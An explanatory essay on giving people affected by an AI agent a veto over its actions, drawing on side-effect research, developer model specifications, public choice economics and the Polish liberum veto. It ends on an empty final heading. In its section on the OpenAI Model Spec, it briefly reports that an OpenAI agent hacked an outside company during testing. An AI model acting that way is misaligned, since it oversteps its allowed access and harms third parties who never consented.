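# Unanimity and individual vetoes as a model for letting affected people block an AI agent's actions

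## What it would mean for each affected person to hold a veto over an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by acting in the world, such as by booking a flight, editing a shared file, sending messages or steering a delivery robot. Its actions often affect people who gave it no instructions. AI safety researchers call the unwanted consequences negative side effects. Economists have an older term, negative externalities, for harms that fall on people outside a decision. One possible safeguard is to let the people an agent affects block its actions. Here, an *affected person* is anyone whose situation an agent's action would change, whether or not they instructed the agent. An *individual veto* is one such person's power to stop the action alone. If every affected person holds a veto, the agent works under a *unanimity rule*, under which an action goes ahead only if nobody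 entitled to object does so.

The rule comes from public choice theory, the branch of economics that studies collective decisions, and most of the evidence about it comes from economics and political history. AI researchers have written little about vetoes over agents. They have written more about agents that weigh harm to others against an action's benefits. Such an agent may still take an action that a veto would block.

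### Ten households and a night route

Suppose a delivery company's AI agent plans a night route past ten households. The company and its customers would gain 75 from the route, in a common unit such as euros, which is 7.5 per household. The noise would harm each household by between 0 and 10, depending on how lightly people there sleep, and the average harm would be 5.

The company could make its agent take the households into account through an *aggregate penalty*, a cost charged to the agent for the summed or averaged harm it does to others. The agent then scores each action like this:

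score = gain − w × (sum of everyone's losses)

The weight w sets how much the harm matters. With w = 1, the route scores 75 − 50 = 25, and the agent goes ahead. The score depends on the total harm, not on how it is spread across the street, so one household losing 10 and another losing nothing counts the same as two losing 5 each. The formula also doesn't require any of the gain to go to the person lying awake. Raising w above 1.5 stops this route, but a route that did the same harm and earned ten times as much could still go ahead.

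The veto rule has a different form. Write Vᵢ(a) for how well things go for person i if the agent takes action a, and Vᵢ(b) for how well they go under the *baseline* b, the state of affairs against which harm and improvement are measured. Then:

the agent may take action a only if Vᵢ(a) ≥ Vᵢ(b) for every affected person i

Here the baseline is the street without the night route, though other baselines are possible and the choice matters a good deal. In economics, a *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The veto rule allows every Pareto improvement and every action that leaves everyone as well off as before, and it blocks all other actions.

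The rule blocks the route on the example street, and would still block it if nine households slept through the noise and the tenth lost only 1, against the company's gain of 75. This assumes the company pays nobody. The households' losses total 50, so the company could in principle compensate all of them and keep 25. Much of the economic literature on unanimity concerns whether such payments can win everyone's consent to projects like this one.

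The inequality doesn't specify who judges whether a household has lost. In an objection version, the agent announces the route and any household can refuse it. In a prediction version, the agent estimates each household's loss and drops the route if any estimate is above zero. These versions can give different results for the same street, since a household of sound sleepers may refuse because it dislikes the company, while one that would lose 3 may not object because it never reads the notice. Objections also take time, and an agent that makes hundreds of small decisions an hour can't ask the neighbours before each one. Prediction is fast, but strictly speaking it gives nobody on the street a veto, and their protection depends on the accuracy of the agent's forecasts. A developer also has to decide how small a chance of harm counts as none, because most actions carry some small chance of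 hurting someone.

### Agents that learn to be considerate

The AI work closest to the prediction version comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called reward. Early methods for avoiding side effects mostly tried to limit the agent's overall impact on its surroundings. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) complements these methods with an agent that estimates what another party would get from an action by working out what reward it would receive in that party's position. This works best when the other party wants roughly the same things as the agent.

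*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) dropped that assumption. It drew on a 2016 remark by Dario Amodei and co-authors: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." On this view, an agent should avoid damaging other people's wellbeing or their ability to act, but change in itself is harmless.

In their set-up one agent learns, and the others use the same environment after it has finished, each following a fixed pattern of behaviour. The designers supply a list of value functions. Each function V gives the future reward that somebody could expect from a given state of the environment, and each has a probability P(V) of being the relevant one. While the agent works, it receives α₁·r₁, where r₁ is the ordinary reward for its own task. On its last step, which leaves the environment in state s′, it receives

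α₁·r₁ + γ·α₂·F(s′)

Here γ is a discount on future reward, F measures how things stand for the others, and α₁ and α₂ are what the researchers call "caring coefficients", the weights on the agent's own reward and on everyone else's. They tried three definitions of F:

- Average: F = Σ P(V)·V(s′), the expected future reward of the others.
- Worst case: F = min V(s′), the lowest value on the list.
- Loss only: F = Σ P(V)·min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state. The agent pays for making others worse off than they were at the start and earns nothing for making them better off.

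The researchers tested the three criteria in a gridworld, a small simulated board where agents move square by square. Six agents, each with its own entrance, wanted to play with a doll, and the first to enter decided where to leave it. Under the average criterion, the first agent left the doll close to the majority. Under the worst-case criterion, it minimised the distance to whoever was furthest away. Under the loss-only criterion, it left the doll where it had found it, because moving it would have put agent 6 at a disadvantage.

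The last result resembles a veto by agent 6, but it depended on the weights. Applying the same formulas to the night route shows how much. In this example, every household starts at a value of zero, all ten are equally probable, there is no discounting, and α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10, as in the doll experiment. Multiplying an average over ten households by 10 gives the plain sum again. Staying off the street scores zero, so the agent takes the route whenever the route's score is positive.

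| What happens on the street | Average | Worst case | Loss only | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten households lose 5 | 25, go | 25, go | 25, go | stop |
| One loses 10, the other nine lose 40 in total | 25, go | −25, stop | 25, go | stop |
| One loses 10, the other nine gain 5 each | 110, go | −25, stop | 65, go | stop |
| One loses 1, the other nine lose nothing | 74, go | 65, go | 74, go | stop |

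The worst-case column matches the veto most often here, which is a little misleading. That criterion measures how badly off the worst-placed person ends up, not how much anyone has lost. If one household is already miserable, its position sets the score almost regardless of what the agent does, and a comfortable household can lose a lot without affecting it. The table doesn't show this because all ten households start at the same level.

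The loss-only criterion is closer to a veto. It compares each person with a baseline, as the veto does, and it doesn't let one neighbour's gain cancel another's loss. But it isn't absolute, because the agent's own reward can still outweigh the penalty unless α₂ is large enough. F reaches its maximum exactly when no value function on the list has fallen below its starting level, so an agent that puts overwhelming weight on F will pick a harmless action whenever it has one. On the example street, protecting one household from a loss of 1 against a gain of 75 takes a weight above 750. Even with such a weight, if every available action hurts somebody, the agent chooses the least harmful one, whereas an agent under a veto may choose none of them.

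Other experiments in the paper show how finite weights affect individuals. In one, five agents may later need a key, and the first agent decides which room to leave it in. With α₂ = 1, it chose the nearest room, which only two of the five could enter. With α₂ = 5, it chose a room open to four, and only with α₂ = 25 did it walk to the common area that all five could reach. At α₂ = 5, the fifth agent cannot get the key, but the shorter walk outweighs that loss in the score.

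In another, agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path to the exit and suffers a loss of 20 whenever anyone crosses it. An agent that gave agent 2 no weight walked straight through. With a weight of 1 it went around, and with a weight of 10 it built a fence, at a loss to itself of 50, which forced agent 3 to take the longer route too. If each held a veto, agent 2 could block the walk through the garden and agent 3 could block the fence, leaving the detour available.

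The average criterion can also lead an agent to help others. In a simulated workshop, a small weight on the next user was enough to make the first agent return a shared key. The first agent lost little or nothing by this, and the other benefited greatly. As the weight rose, the first agent began hauling materials for its successor, and the average reward of the two fell. A veto can't produce either kind of help, because it only forbids harm.

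The paper's best evidence for modelling other people separately comes from a shared-kitchen example. It compares a considerate agent, which models others this way, with one that protects only its own ability to do future tasks, a method adapted from earlier work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. Both agents learned to close the fridge so that the next cook's ingredients did not spoil. But when the next cook had a peanut allergy, the second agent gave the kitchen an ordinary clean, which left that cook unable to work at all. The considerate agent used one more step to disinfect the kitchen.

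These are toy results, and in most of the experiments the researchers told the agent exactly what the others valued. The results show what each criterion implies once the losses are known, but not that an agent can find out what strangers stand to lose, which is the hard part of the prediction version. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate list of value functions could make the agent's behaviour harmful, and that a penalty on the last step may give the agent a reason never to finish.

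Their remaining worry is that people's rewards may differ greatly in scale, so the designers have to find weights that make them comparable. The veto has an advantage over any sum here because it compares Vᵢ(a) only with Vᵢ(b), the same person's position with and without the action. Nobody has to decide whether a lost night's sleep in one house equals one in the next.

### What developers currently tell their models about outsiders

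Many AI agents run on large language models, and developers set out the conduct they want in long public documents. Two of the best-known documents give outsiders some protection without giving them a veto.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a principle on controlling side effects to its Model Spec on September 12, 2025, after it had released an agent that could act in the world. In the October edition, OpenAI (2025) told its models to prefer approaches that are minimally disruptive "to the user, as well as non-users", and reversible ones where possible. A delivery agent following that instruction would have a reason to look for a quieter street. But under the same edition, the model and the user agree between themselves on which side effects are acceptable. The model considers third parties' likely preferences, among others', when it interprets an instruction,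 but third parties have no authority of their own. Beyond its fixed rules, OpenAI gives all authority to whoever supplies the system-level settings, to developers and to users.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of the values concern outsiders. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimization includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports some of the worked examples. A model trying to get a 150-dollar airline fee cancelled may not invent a death in the family to qualify for an exception. A model writing a party invitation must not mention a friend's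 recent decision to stop drinking. The airline and the friend both benefit without having to object or even know what the model is doing.

The same revision changed the authority level of the side-effects principle. In the October 2025 edition it was a root-level rule, which no user or developer could override. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorization and trade-offs. The 2025 edition defined user-level instructions as defaults that users and developers could explicitly set aside. If the term keeps that meaning, the people instructing the agent can now waive the principle, whereas a veto would give that power to the people harmed by the side effects. The change may matter less than it seems, because the 2025 edition had separate root-level rules against direct physical harm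 and lawbreaking, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

A model follows any such document only as far as training succeeds. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. It also reports that the revision came after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an outside company, during testing. A right to object would have done little for Hugging Face, since nobody announced the action in advance.

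Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, as it stood in June 2026, reserves the word "principals" for those whose instructions its model Claude should give weight to, namely Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and their users. Claude should also give weight to the interests of third parties. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing it. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat instructions that arrive inside an email or a document as information, not as commands. So if a household on the night route wrote to object, Claude should treat the message as evidence about the household's interests and weigh those interests alongside other considerations.

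That is less than a veto. Anthropic does want the model to honour one kind of stop request even when the model disagrees, reasoning that stopping is rarely harmful and that the power to order a stop is an important safety mechanism. But the request has to come from Anthropic, and the ten households have no equivalent power.

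## Wicksell, Buchanan and Tullock on unanimous consent

The economic case for giving every person a veto began with taxes. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell published an essay on how a parliament could stop making people pay for things they don't want. In the English translation, *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958), he describes his proposal as more a method for achieving whatever justice is attainable than a new principle. In 1962 the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock published a general theory of decision rules, *The Calculus of Consent*. In *The Calculus of Consent: A Wicksellian Retrospective*, Wagner (1988) counts only three citations of Wicksell in the book but finds his essay central to it. Neither Wicksell's essay nor Buchanan and Tullock's book is about machines, so any lesson for AI agents is an inference.

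### Spending and financing in a single vote

Parliaments commonly decide on spending in one vote and on taxes in another. Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, argues that this separation keeps them from setting what a project is worth to people against what those people will pay. Wicksell wanted public spending to be as fair as an ordinary purchase, in which nobody pays more for a thing than they think it is worth. Thomas and Filoso (2026), in *The Impossible Unanimity*, between them describe a procedure along these lines:

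1. Whoever proposes a new expenditure also proposes how to divide its cost.
2. Parliament votes on the two together, as one package.
3. The package passes only if everyone, or nearly everyone, agrees.
4. If it fails, members look for another division of the cost that all of them can accept.
5. If no division wins agreement, parliament drops the project.

Wicksell held that if a project is worth more than it costs, there is always, in theory, a way to divide the cost that everyone would accept. He took a complete failure to find one as proof, and the only possible proof, that the project is not worth the sacrifice.

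Suppose the ten households on the example street consider a noise barrier that costs 50. Five light sleepers value it at 10 each and five sound sleepers at 2 each, so it is worth 60 in all. The first proposal splits the cost equally, at 5 per household. The sound sleepers vote no because they would pay 5 for something worth 2 to them. A second proposal charges the light sleepers 9 each and the sound sleepers 1 each. It raises the same 50, leaves every household better off by 1, and passes. A barrier costing 70 would fail under any split, because the total cost would exceed the total benefit of 60 and at least one household would have to pay more than the barrier is worth to it.

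In symbols, let bᵢ be the barrier's benefit to household i, C its cost and tᵢ the household's share of that cost. Then:

shares with tᵢ ≤ bᵢ for everyone and Σtᵢ = C exist exactly when Σbᵢ ≥ C

This supports Wicksell's claim that an acceptable split exists, but it doesn't show that anybody will find it. Members would need to know each bᵢ, and a light sleeper can save money by claiming to sleep soundly. Filoso credits Wicksell with seeing that people understate what they would pay for something they will enjoy anyway. A failed search may mean that the project is worthless or only that somebody bluffed too long, so "proof" is too strong a word.

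A package that passes by full unanimity meets the veto condition, Vᵢ(a) ≥ Vᵢ(b) for everyone, but the action a now includes the payments. With payments, the night route could now pass. If the company's agent offered each household its own loss plus 1, every household would have a reason to agree, and the company would still keep 15. But as Filoso points out, only the decision is voluntary. Once a package has passed, the state collects the taxes by force.

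In Wicksell's scheme, members of parliament hold the vetoes, not ordinary people. According to Wagner (2008), in *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)*, Wicksell assumed that proportional representation would make parliament resemble the Swedish population, so that agreement within parliament would come close to agreement among the people. Blankart (1998), in *Was Knut Wicksell a conservative or a radical?*, considers this the radical part of the plan, because with a general franchise and proportional representation, the unanimity requirement would have helped shift the tax burden from the poor to the rich. In his seventh chapter, Wicksell also exempts from the unanimity rule spending that the state already owes to third parties, since parliament has to approve some way of covering it. An AI agent already bound by a contract or a law would present the same difficulty.

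Wicksell thought government would take on more work under his rule rather than be paralysed by it, because the bitter opposition to many useful institutions would fade once people knew they could never pay more than they or their representatives had accepted. In his fifth chapter, he says the first and most important consequence is that taxes would stop looking like a burden. By analogy, neighbours who could refuse a delivery agent might be more willing to let a company try one out, though nobody has shown that they would be.

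An objection from German public finance bears on that analogy. In *Knut Wicksell als Ökonom* (Grossekettler, Hagemann and colleagues, 1998), Heinz Grossekettler argues that the unanimity rule is meant to make the users, the payers and the deciders the same people. That suits clubs and cooperatives, which are funded by members' contributions, much better than a state funded by general taxes. People near an AI agent are even less like a club. On the night route, the customers get the parcels, the company makes the decisions, and the households, which never joined any group with them, lose sleep.

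### Approximate unanimity and a fair start

Wicksell accepted *approximate unanimity*, the agreement of a very large majority, because he saw problems with requiring everyone to agree. As Wagner describes the trade-off, full unanimity would guarantee that nobody pays for an activity they don't support, but working out arrangements that everybody accepts would cost too much. Filoso adds that one refusal could block what nearly everyone wants and that a veto invites blackmail. Thomas lists obstruction by a minority with veto power among the five sources of political injustice that concerned Wicksell.

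The size of the majority is less clear. Wagner gives three quarters or seven eighths, while Filoso lists three quarters, five eighths and seven eighths, in that order. Five eighths may be a slip, because it breaks the ascending order and would let the majority override more than a third of the members, which is hardly close to unanimity. Neither author quotes Wicksell's own sentence.

Under any of these fractions, the veto belongs to a minority of a certain size rather than to each individual. In a group of ten, three quarters means eight votes, and those eight can impose a burden on the other two. A household that alone suffers from the night route has no protection unless enough neighbours side with it. Filoso counts sixteen American states with a rule that looks similar, requiring a supermajority to raise taxes, but their thresholds apply to revenue alone, whereas Wicksell wanted members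 to judge a tax together with the spending it would fund.

Wicksell also required a fair starting distribution of property, because a rule under which nobody may lose protects unfair holdings along with fair ones. "It would be absurd to speak of a just part of an unjust whole," he wrote (quoted in Filoso). Wagner, in *Knut Wicksell and Contemporary Political Economy*, explains that Wicksell likewise refused to call the results of free competition just, because any judgment of them depends on what each participant started with. Wicksell wanted heavy inheritance taxes to correct the initial distribution, and only then taxation by consent.

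Correcting an unjust distribution would require the rich to lose something, and under a unanimity rule they could refuse. Filoso concludes that Wicksell never found one set of rules that would produce both consent and a just distribution.

Wicksell's two best-known successors each gave up one of his conditions. Richard Musgrave, who helped bring the essay into English, divided the government's budget into branches. One branch redistributes income by compulsion, according to ability to pay. Once that has given people a fairer start, another provides public services as Wicksell proposed. Buchanan, who translated the essay as a young man, kept the requirement of consent but applied it to the choice of a constitution. Filoso thinks he dropped the condition about distribution and turned a theory of justice into a theory of efficient agreement. *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2006) also traces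 both men's work to the essay and reports that scholars generally see their readings of it as radically different.

The disagreement matters for an agent that works on a street with rich and poor households. On Musgrave's reading, the households' vetoes deserve respect only after somebody has dealt with the inequality by other means. Buchanan's reading is that their agreement justifies an action, and nobody has to judge their starting positions first.

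### Two costs of a decision rule

Buchanan and Tullock asked what decision rule a sensible person would choose for a group before knowing which decisions will come up. In their sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they compare rules by the number of members who must agree before the group acts. Call that number K and the size of the group N. Two kinds of cost depend on K:

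- *External costs*, C(K), are the costs the person expects to bear from other people's actions and decisions.
- *Decision-making costs*, D(K), are the time and effort spent reaching the required agreement.

C(K) and D(K) are both expectations over a whole series of decisions, discounted to their present value. The person chooses the K that minimizes their sum.

External costs are highest when K = 1 and any member can act in the name of all. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town that pays for road repairs out of property taxes and lets any resident order them. Each resident may get the entire benefit of a repair outside their own house while paying a small part of the bill, so the town spends too much on roads. Requiring two residents to agree reduces the number of unwanted orders, and requiring three reduces it further. But as long as the group can act against a member's wishes, the person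 now choosing the rule may turn out to be that member. The expected external cost reaches zero only when everyone must agree (K = N), because people don't knowingly consent to a harm they could prevent.

In their seventh chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock use an oil field to show that a joint decision can itself cause harm. Many owners drill into one pool, and each reduces what the others can extract. An owner with unusually modern equipment may welcome joint limits on drilling but lose the vote on the quotas, because the majority have older equipment and different limits suit them. The other owners still impose a cost on that owner, although the total may be smaller than before. Buchanan and Tullock complained that economists, who had written a great deal about the harm private firms do to outsiders, had written almost nothing about the harm majorities do to minorities.

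Decision-making costs, by contrast, rise as more people must agree. The eighth chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains why they rise so steeply near unanimity. A group of six that requires unanimity and a group of ten that requires any six members both need six people to agree. In the group of ten, if one member asks for too much, the others can turn to one of the four people left over. The group of six has no substitutes, so each member has reason to bargain hard over what they get for consenting. Buchanan and Tullock think the cost of unanimity in a large group might approach infinity if one also counts the deals that never happen.

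Suppose the ten households jointly run an agent that schedules deliveries and parking on their street, and they are deciding how many of them must approve a change to its timetable. They are also considering letting it carry out emergency repairs inside their homes, where a mistake could flood or burn down a house. The table shows how the two costs combine, using invented numbers for each household's expected costs.

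| Households that must agree | Decision-making costs | Timetable: external costs | Timetable: total | Repairs: external costs | Repairs: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 81 | 81 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 2 | 49 | 51 | 390 | 392 |
| 5 | 6 | 25 | 31 | 370 | 376 |
| 6 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 350 | 359 |
| 7 | 14 | 9 | 23 | 320 | 334 |
| 8 | 22 | 4 | 26 | 270 | 292 |
| 9 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 150 | 190 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

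The total is lowest when seven households must agree on the timetable, and when all ten must agree on repairs. The row for nine shows why these differ. If nine must agree, the group can still act against one household, and each household has a one in ten chance of being that one. An expected cost of 1 for the timetable therefore means a loss of 10 for the household that is overruled, which is about what a badly timed delivery might cost. For repairs, an expected cost of 150 means a loss of 1,500.

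Buchanan and Tullock compare the total with the cost of making no joint decision. Suppose that without a shared timetable each household would lose 60 to congestion and missed parcels. Joint control is then worth having under any rule that requires three to nine households to agree, but not under unanimity, which costs 100. People who insisted on a veto over every timetable change would do better to give up the shared agent. For repairs, suppose that going without the agent costs each household 120. Unanimity is then the only rule worth accepting, and if going without cost just 60, the households should keep the agent out of their homes. Buchanan and Tullock expected that where a group could take away somebody's basic rights or property, a rational person might prefer to put up with the costs of private arrangements unless the rule came close to unanimity.

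Their real example comes from town planning and resembles the night route. When an owner wants to use land in a way the zoning rules forbid, some American towns let any 20 per cent of the nearby owners block the change. This rule is weaker than an individual veto. A neighbour who turns down reasonable compensation can't be sure that enough others will join the protest, and so has less to gain by holding out.

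The model gives no special status to a simple majority. In the table, six is one of ten possible rules and would be the best only by coincidence. Buchanan and Tullock say that anyone who thinks majority rule is special has to show that one of the cost curves bends sharply at the halfway point. They also conclude that a rational person will want several rules, with stricter ones where the possible harm is greater. For AI agents, this supports something close to a veto over actions that could make people lose their homes, savings or health, rather than a single veto covering everything an agent does.

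The eighth chapter also bears on where a veto could work, because agreement is harder to reach in larger groups. A majority takes 51 people in a country of 100 voters and 501 in a country of 1,000, although the harm an individual fears from a bad decision may be much the same in both. Small groups can therefore use stricter rules. An agent whose actions affect three neighbours might reasonably need consent from all three, while one that changes the traffic flow of a whole city could not get everyone's consent.

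Neighbours who are alike and know each other bargain less stubbornly, but they also have less to fear from one another's votes. In a divided community, people have more reason to want a veto but find unanimous agreement harder to reach, so Buchanan and Tullock argue that such communities should decide fewer things jointly. Their theory also implies that people who can leave face less risk, since they need not suffer more from a group's decisions than they would from moving away. Someone who can easily avoid an AI agent, for example by using another shop, therefore needs a veto less than someone who lives on its route.

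This argument depends mostly on the shape of the curves, which Buchanan and Tullock derive by reasoning, without measurements. They concede that choosing among rules in this way is harder to test than a claim about a particular policy. In the invented table, cutting the cost of unanimous agreement from 100 to 20 would make unanimity the best rule for the timetable too. More generally, Buchanan and Tullock say that a rational person would always want unanimity if agreement cost nothing.

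That statement depends on compensation. Suppose a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' houses. If the smoke costs the neighbours more than cleaning it up would cost the factory, they could pay for the equipment and still be better off, and everyone could agree to that. If no such deal is possible even with free bargaining, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that the harm is "only apparent and not real". This is hard to accept as it stands, because a poor family may suffer badly from the smoke and have nothing to offer the factory. Including Wicksell's condition about a fair start would at least have acknowledged the problem. If the family held a veto, the factory would have to pay instead, so the outcome depends heavily on who holds the right to begin with.

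### Consent to rules and consent to actions

Buchanan and Tullock reserved unanimity for choosing the rules. A majority, or whatever number the rules specify, could then make the individual decisions. They reasoned that people choosing rules don't yet know which side of later decisions they will be on, so each person does well to judge a rule as if they might turn out to be anyone in the group. A selfish person and an altruist may then choose the same rule. Buchanan and Tullock compare this to players settling the rules of a game before it starts, when nobody can tell which rule will help them in a particular round.

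In the street example, suppose each trip by the delivery agent benefits nine households by 3 and harms the tenth by 10, with the harmed household varying at random and no payments between households. If every household can veto every trip, the agent never makes one, because each trip hurts somebody. Suppose instead that the households vote once, in advance, on a rule that permits any trip whose total benefits exceed its total harm. Over 100 trips, each household can expect 90 gains of 3 and 10 losses of 10, a net gain of 170, so all ten have reason to vote for the rule.

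The two kinds of consent correspond to different conditions. The veto condition has to hold for every single action, while unanimous consent to a rule R requires only

E[Vᵢ(R)] ≥ E[Vᵢ(b)] for every person i

where E stands for the value that the person expects at the time of choosing. Meeting the second condition doesn't ensure the first. Buchanan and Tullock accept that even the best constitution will produce some decisions that leave people worse off. In their view, the savings in bargaining make up for it.

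Agreeing on general rules has a practical advantage for AI agents, because a company could ask the neighbours once about operating hours, noise limits and a standard payment for disturbance. The agent would then have to follow those rules reliably, and the neighbours would need a way to check that it did. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents already set general rules for how agents should behave, but neither company makes those rules depend on the agreement of outsiders its agents may affect. They therefore lack the consent that gives rules their authority in Buchanan and Tullock's theory.

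The argument is weakest when people can see in advance who will lose. If the agent's only charging point stands outside the tenth house, that household will lose every time. It expects to lose 1,000 over the 100 trips, so it has no reason to accept the rule. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that their theory has little relevance to a society so sharply split that lasting coalitions form and one of them already has the advantage when the constitution is written. A street could split in a similar way between people who own agents and people who don't. If non-owners know that they will mostly bear the noise and seldom receive the parcels, they have good reason to want vetoes over particular actions, or at least a rule that includes payments.

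To vote on its first rule, a group already needs a rule for that vote. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that this regress has no end and assume unanimity at the constitutional stage. A company that lets its agent operate until the neighbours have agreed on rules assumes instead that it needs no consent in the meantime, which favours the company.

### Majority rule when nobody can bargain

In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), the political scientist Douglas Rae reached a different answer from Buchanan and Tullock. He too imagined a person choosing a rule without knowing what proposals would follow. This person wants the group neither to adopt proposals they oppose nor to reject proposals they support. Rae counted both outcomes as equally bad and left the costs of reaching agreement out of the model. If members are as likely to support a proposal as to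 oppose it, independently of one another, majority rule makes these outcomes least frequent. Michael Taylor's *Proof of a Theorem on Majority Rule* gave a general proof the same year.

For ten households, the chances work out like this:

| Households that must agree | Adopted against your wishes | Rejected against your wishes | Disappointed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.9% | 0% | 49.9% |
| 5 | 25.0% | 12.7% | 37.7% |
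| 6 | 12.7% | 25.0% | 37.7% |
| 8 | 1.0% | 45.5% | 46.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

Under unanimity, a household never has to live with a change it opposes, but it almost never gets a change it wants, because all ten households agree on only about one proposal in a thousand. It is disappointed exactly as often as it would be if any single household could impose a change. Because the number of households is even, requiring five votes works as well as requiring six.

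Majority rule disappoints the fewest people. If s of the N members support a proposal, adopting it disappoints N − s people and rejecting it disappoints s, so adoption disappoints fewer people whenever s is more than half of N. Someone who could be any member of the group therefore has the lowest risk of disappointment under majority rule. The percentages in the table depend on even odds, but this argument works for any odds that are the same for everyone.

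Since Rae's model has no decision-making costs, Buchanan and Tullock would have predicted unanimity. Rae's result differs because he gives equal weight to two disappointments, seeing a proposal one opposes pass and seeing a proposal one supports fail. In Buchanan and Tullock's model, external costs fall to zero under unanimity even if members block proposals. Losses from worthwhile deals that fall through count as decision-making costs, and free bargaining eliminates them because the winners pay the losers to agree. Rae's members can't pay each other or amend a proposal, so one refusal ends it under unanimity, and the loss to everyone who wanted it counts in full. In 1975 Rae extended the criticism to the advantage that a veto gives the status quo.

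Changing the weights brings the two results closer together. Let h be the harm from an unwanted action and g the loss from missing a wanted one. Adoption is then better when s × g is greater than (N − s) × h. Unanimity is the best rule only if the group should refuse to act even when everyone but one person is in favour, which requires

h > (N − 1) × g

In the group of ten, unanimity is justified only if the harm to the one opponent is more than nine times what each supporter stands to gain. If a mistimed delivery harms one household by 10 and a useful one benefits another by 10, the stakes fit Rae's assumption of equal weights, and a majority should decide. If the harm is a burnt house, valued at 1,500, and each supporter gains a convenience worth 10, the ratio is 150, which is enough to justify unanimity in any group of up to 150 people.

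The better model for an AI agent depends partly on whether the agent can make offers. A delivery robot that has half a second to choose a path can't negotiate with the people on the pavement, so its situation is close to the one Rae describes, and giving each person a veto would often block actions that most of them want. A company planning a route weeks ahead has time to pay for the disturbance it causes. If it refuses to pay, it is partly responsible for the losses that Rae attributes to the veto.

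## The Polish liberum veto

For more than a century, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, one of the largest states in Europe, worked under a stricter rule than the one Wicksell later proposed. The parliament, called the Sejm, consisted of an elected king, a senate and a chamber of deputies. Under the *liberum veto*, or free veto, any one deputy could end a session by saying "I do not allow it". This voided everything the Sejm had agreed in that session, including laws that nobody opposed.

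People often blame this rule for the destruction of the state, whose neighbours finished dividing it up in 1795. Historians disagree about how much blame the rule deserves. Their work isn't about AI, so this section's comparisons with agents are inferences.

### From consent to broken sessions

From 1505, no law could bind the whole country unless the king, the senate and the deputies all approved it. The deputies came from local assemblies of nobles, called sejmiks, which gave them instructions. Mindaugas Šapoka's *Liberum veto*, on ldkistorija.lt, describes an older custom in which the minority joined the majority. Regional meetings settled many disagreements before the Sejm opened. If a deputy still objected, the others treated his objection as a request from his whole district and either reconsidered or pressed him to give way. An objection usually stopped only a single measure. In 1611,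 for example, the Sejm dropped some resolutions and passed others.

In 1652 the deputy Władysław Siciński refused to let the Sejm continue past its legal time limit. Many accounts call this the first liberum veto, although he blocked only the extension. It set a dangerous precedent because the king approved all of a session's laws together at the end, so a session that ended early produced none. In 1669 Adam Olizar, a deputy from Kyiv, stopped a Sejm before it had finished deliberating. In 1688 a session collapsed before the deputies had even elected a speaker.

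The meaning of an objection also changed. Grześkowiak-Krwawicz (2004), in *Veto — wolność — władza w polskiej myśli politycznej wieku XVIII*, finds that in the early seventeenth century, "one man makes the law here" was a serious complaint. Even deputies who blocked a measure preferred to invoke the nobles back home. By the eighteenth century, many nobles saw the power to refuse as a personal right and the essence of their freedom. In a 1696 law, the Sejm called the veto a unique cardinal right on which the nobles' liberties rested.

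Reformers attacked the veto in 1764, when the throne was vacant. Zielińska recounts in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej* that the future chancellor Andrzej Zamoyski urged deputies in a speech on 16 May to replace it with majority voting. The reforms of the next two years allowed majority decisions on most economic and tax matters. Russia then forced a treaty on the country that restored the veto, though Šapoka notes that a limit on its use in tax questions dates from 1768. The Constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the veto.

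### Why the counts differ

Between 1573 and 1763 the Sejm met about 150 times, and 53 of those sessions passed no laws. The common statement that a third of sessions failed comes from these figures, which include failures from any cause. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of the 53 to the veto.

The causes of failed sessions are hard to separate because opponents could make a formal protest, refuse an extension or obstruct business until time ran out. In 1746 deputies objected to bringing candles into the chamber, which prevented the debate from continuing after dark. Perłakowski (2021), in *Between Liberty and Crisis*, distinguishes the veto from the *liberum rumpo*, the right to break up the debates at a given stage, and considers the latter the real menace. A historian who counts only formal protests will therefore find fewer wrecked sessions than one who includes every kind of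 obstruction.

The count for 1697 to 1763, when two kings from Saxony ruled the country, shows how much depends on such choices. Jędruch's figure for this period is 28 terminated sessions. Going through Perłakowski's account session by session gives between 22 and 26, depending on how one treats four doubtful cases:

- In 1701 the Sejm broke off after less than three weeks and met again in December.
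- In 1718 it adjourned without finishing its business, but its laws stood.
- In 1728 the king called the session off because he was ill.
- In 1733 the king died while the Sejm was sitting.

Historians agree much more closely about the worst years. Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only the Sejm of 1736 passed any laws, and it met with Saxon and Russian troops present. The other thirteen sessions in Perłakowski's account failed, the last of them in 1762 after four days.

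### Who used the veto, and who paid for it

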